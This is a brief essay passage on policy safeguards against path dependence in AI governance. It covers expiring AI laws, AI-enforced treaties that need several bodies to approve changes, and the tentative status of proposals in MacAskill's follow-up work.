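Some safeguards need much less power. Legislators can write AI laws that expire unless a later parliament renews them. Governments can do the same with AI-enforced treaties, and can require several independent bodies to approve any change to the systems that enforce them. An expiry date would also end a good rule if its supporters lost interest, so it is better suited to restrictions that might turn out to be mistakes than to basic protections such as free elections. There is little evidence on which of these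 measures would work. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, the sequel to the essay on path dependence, describes its proposals as only "potential actions, at this stage".
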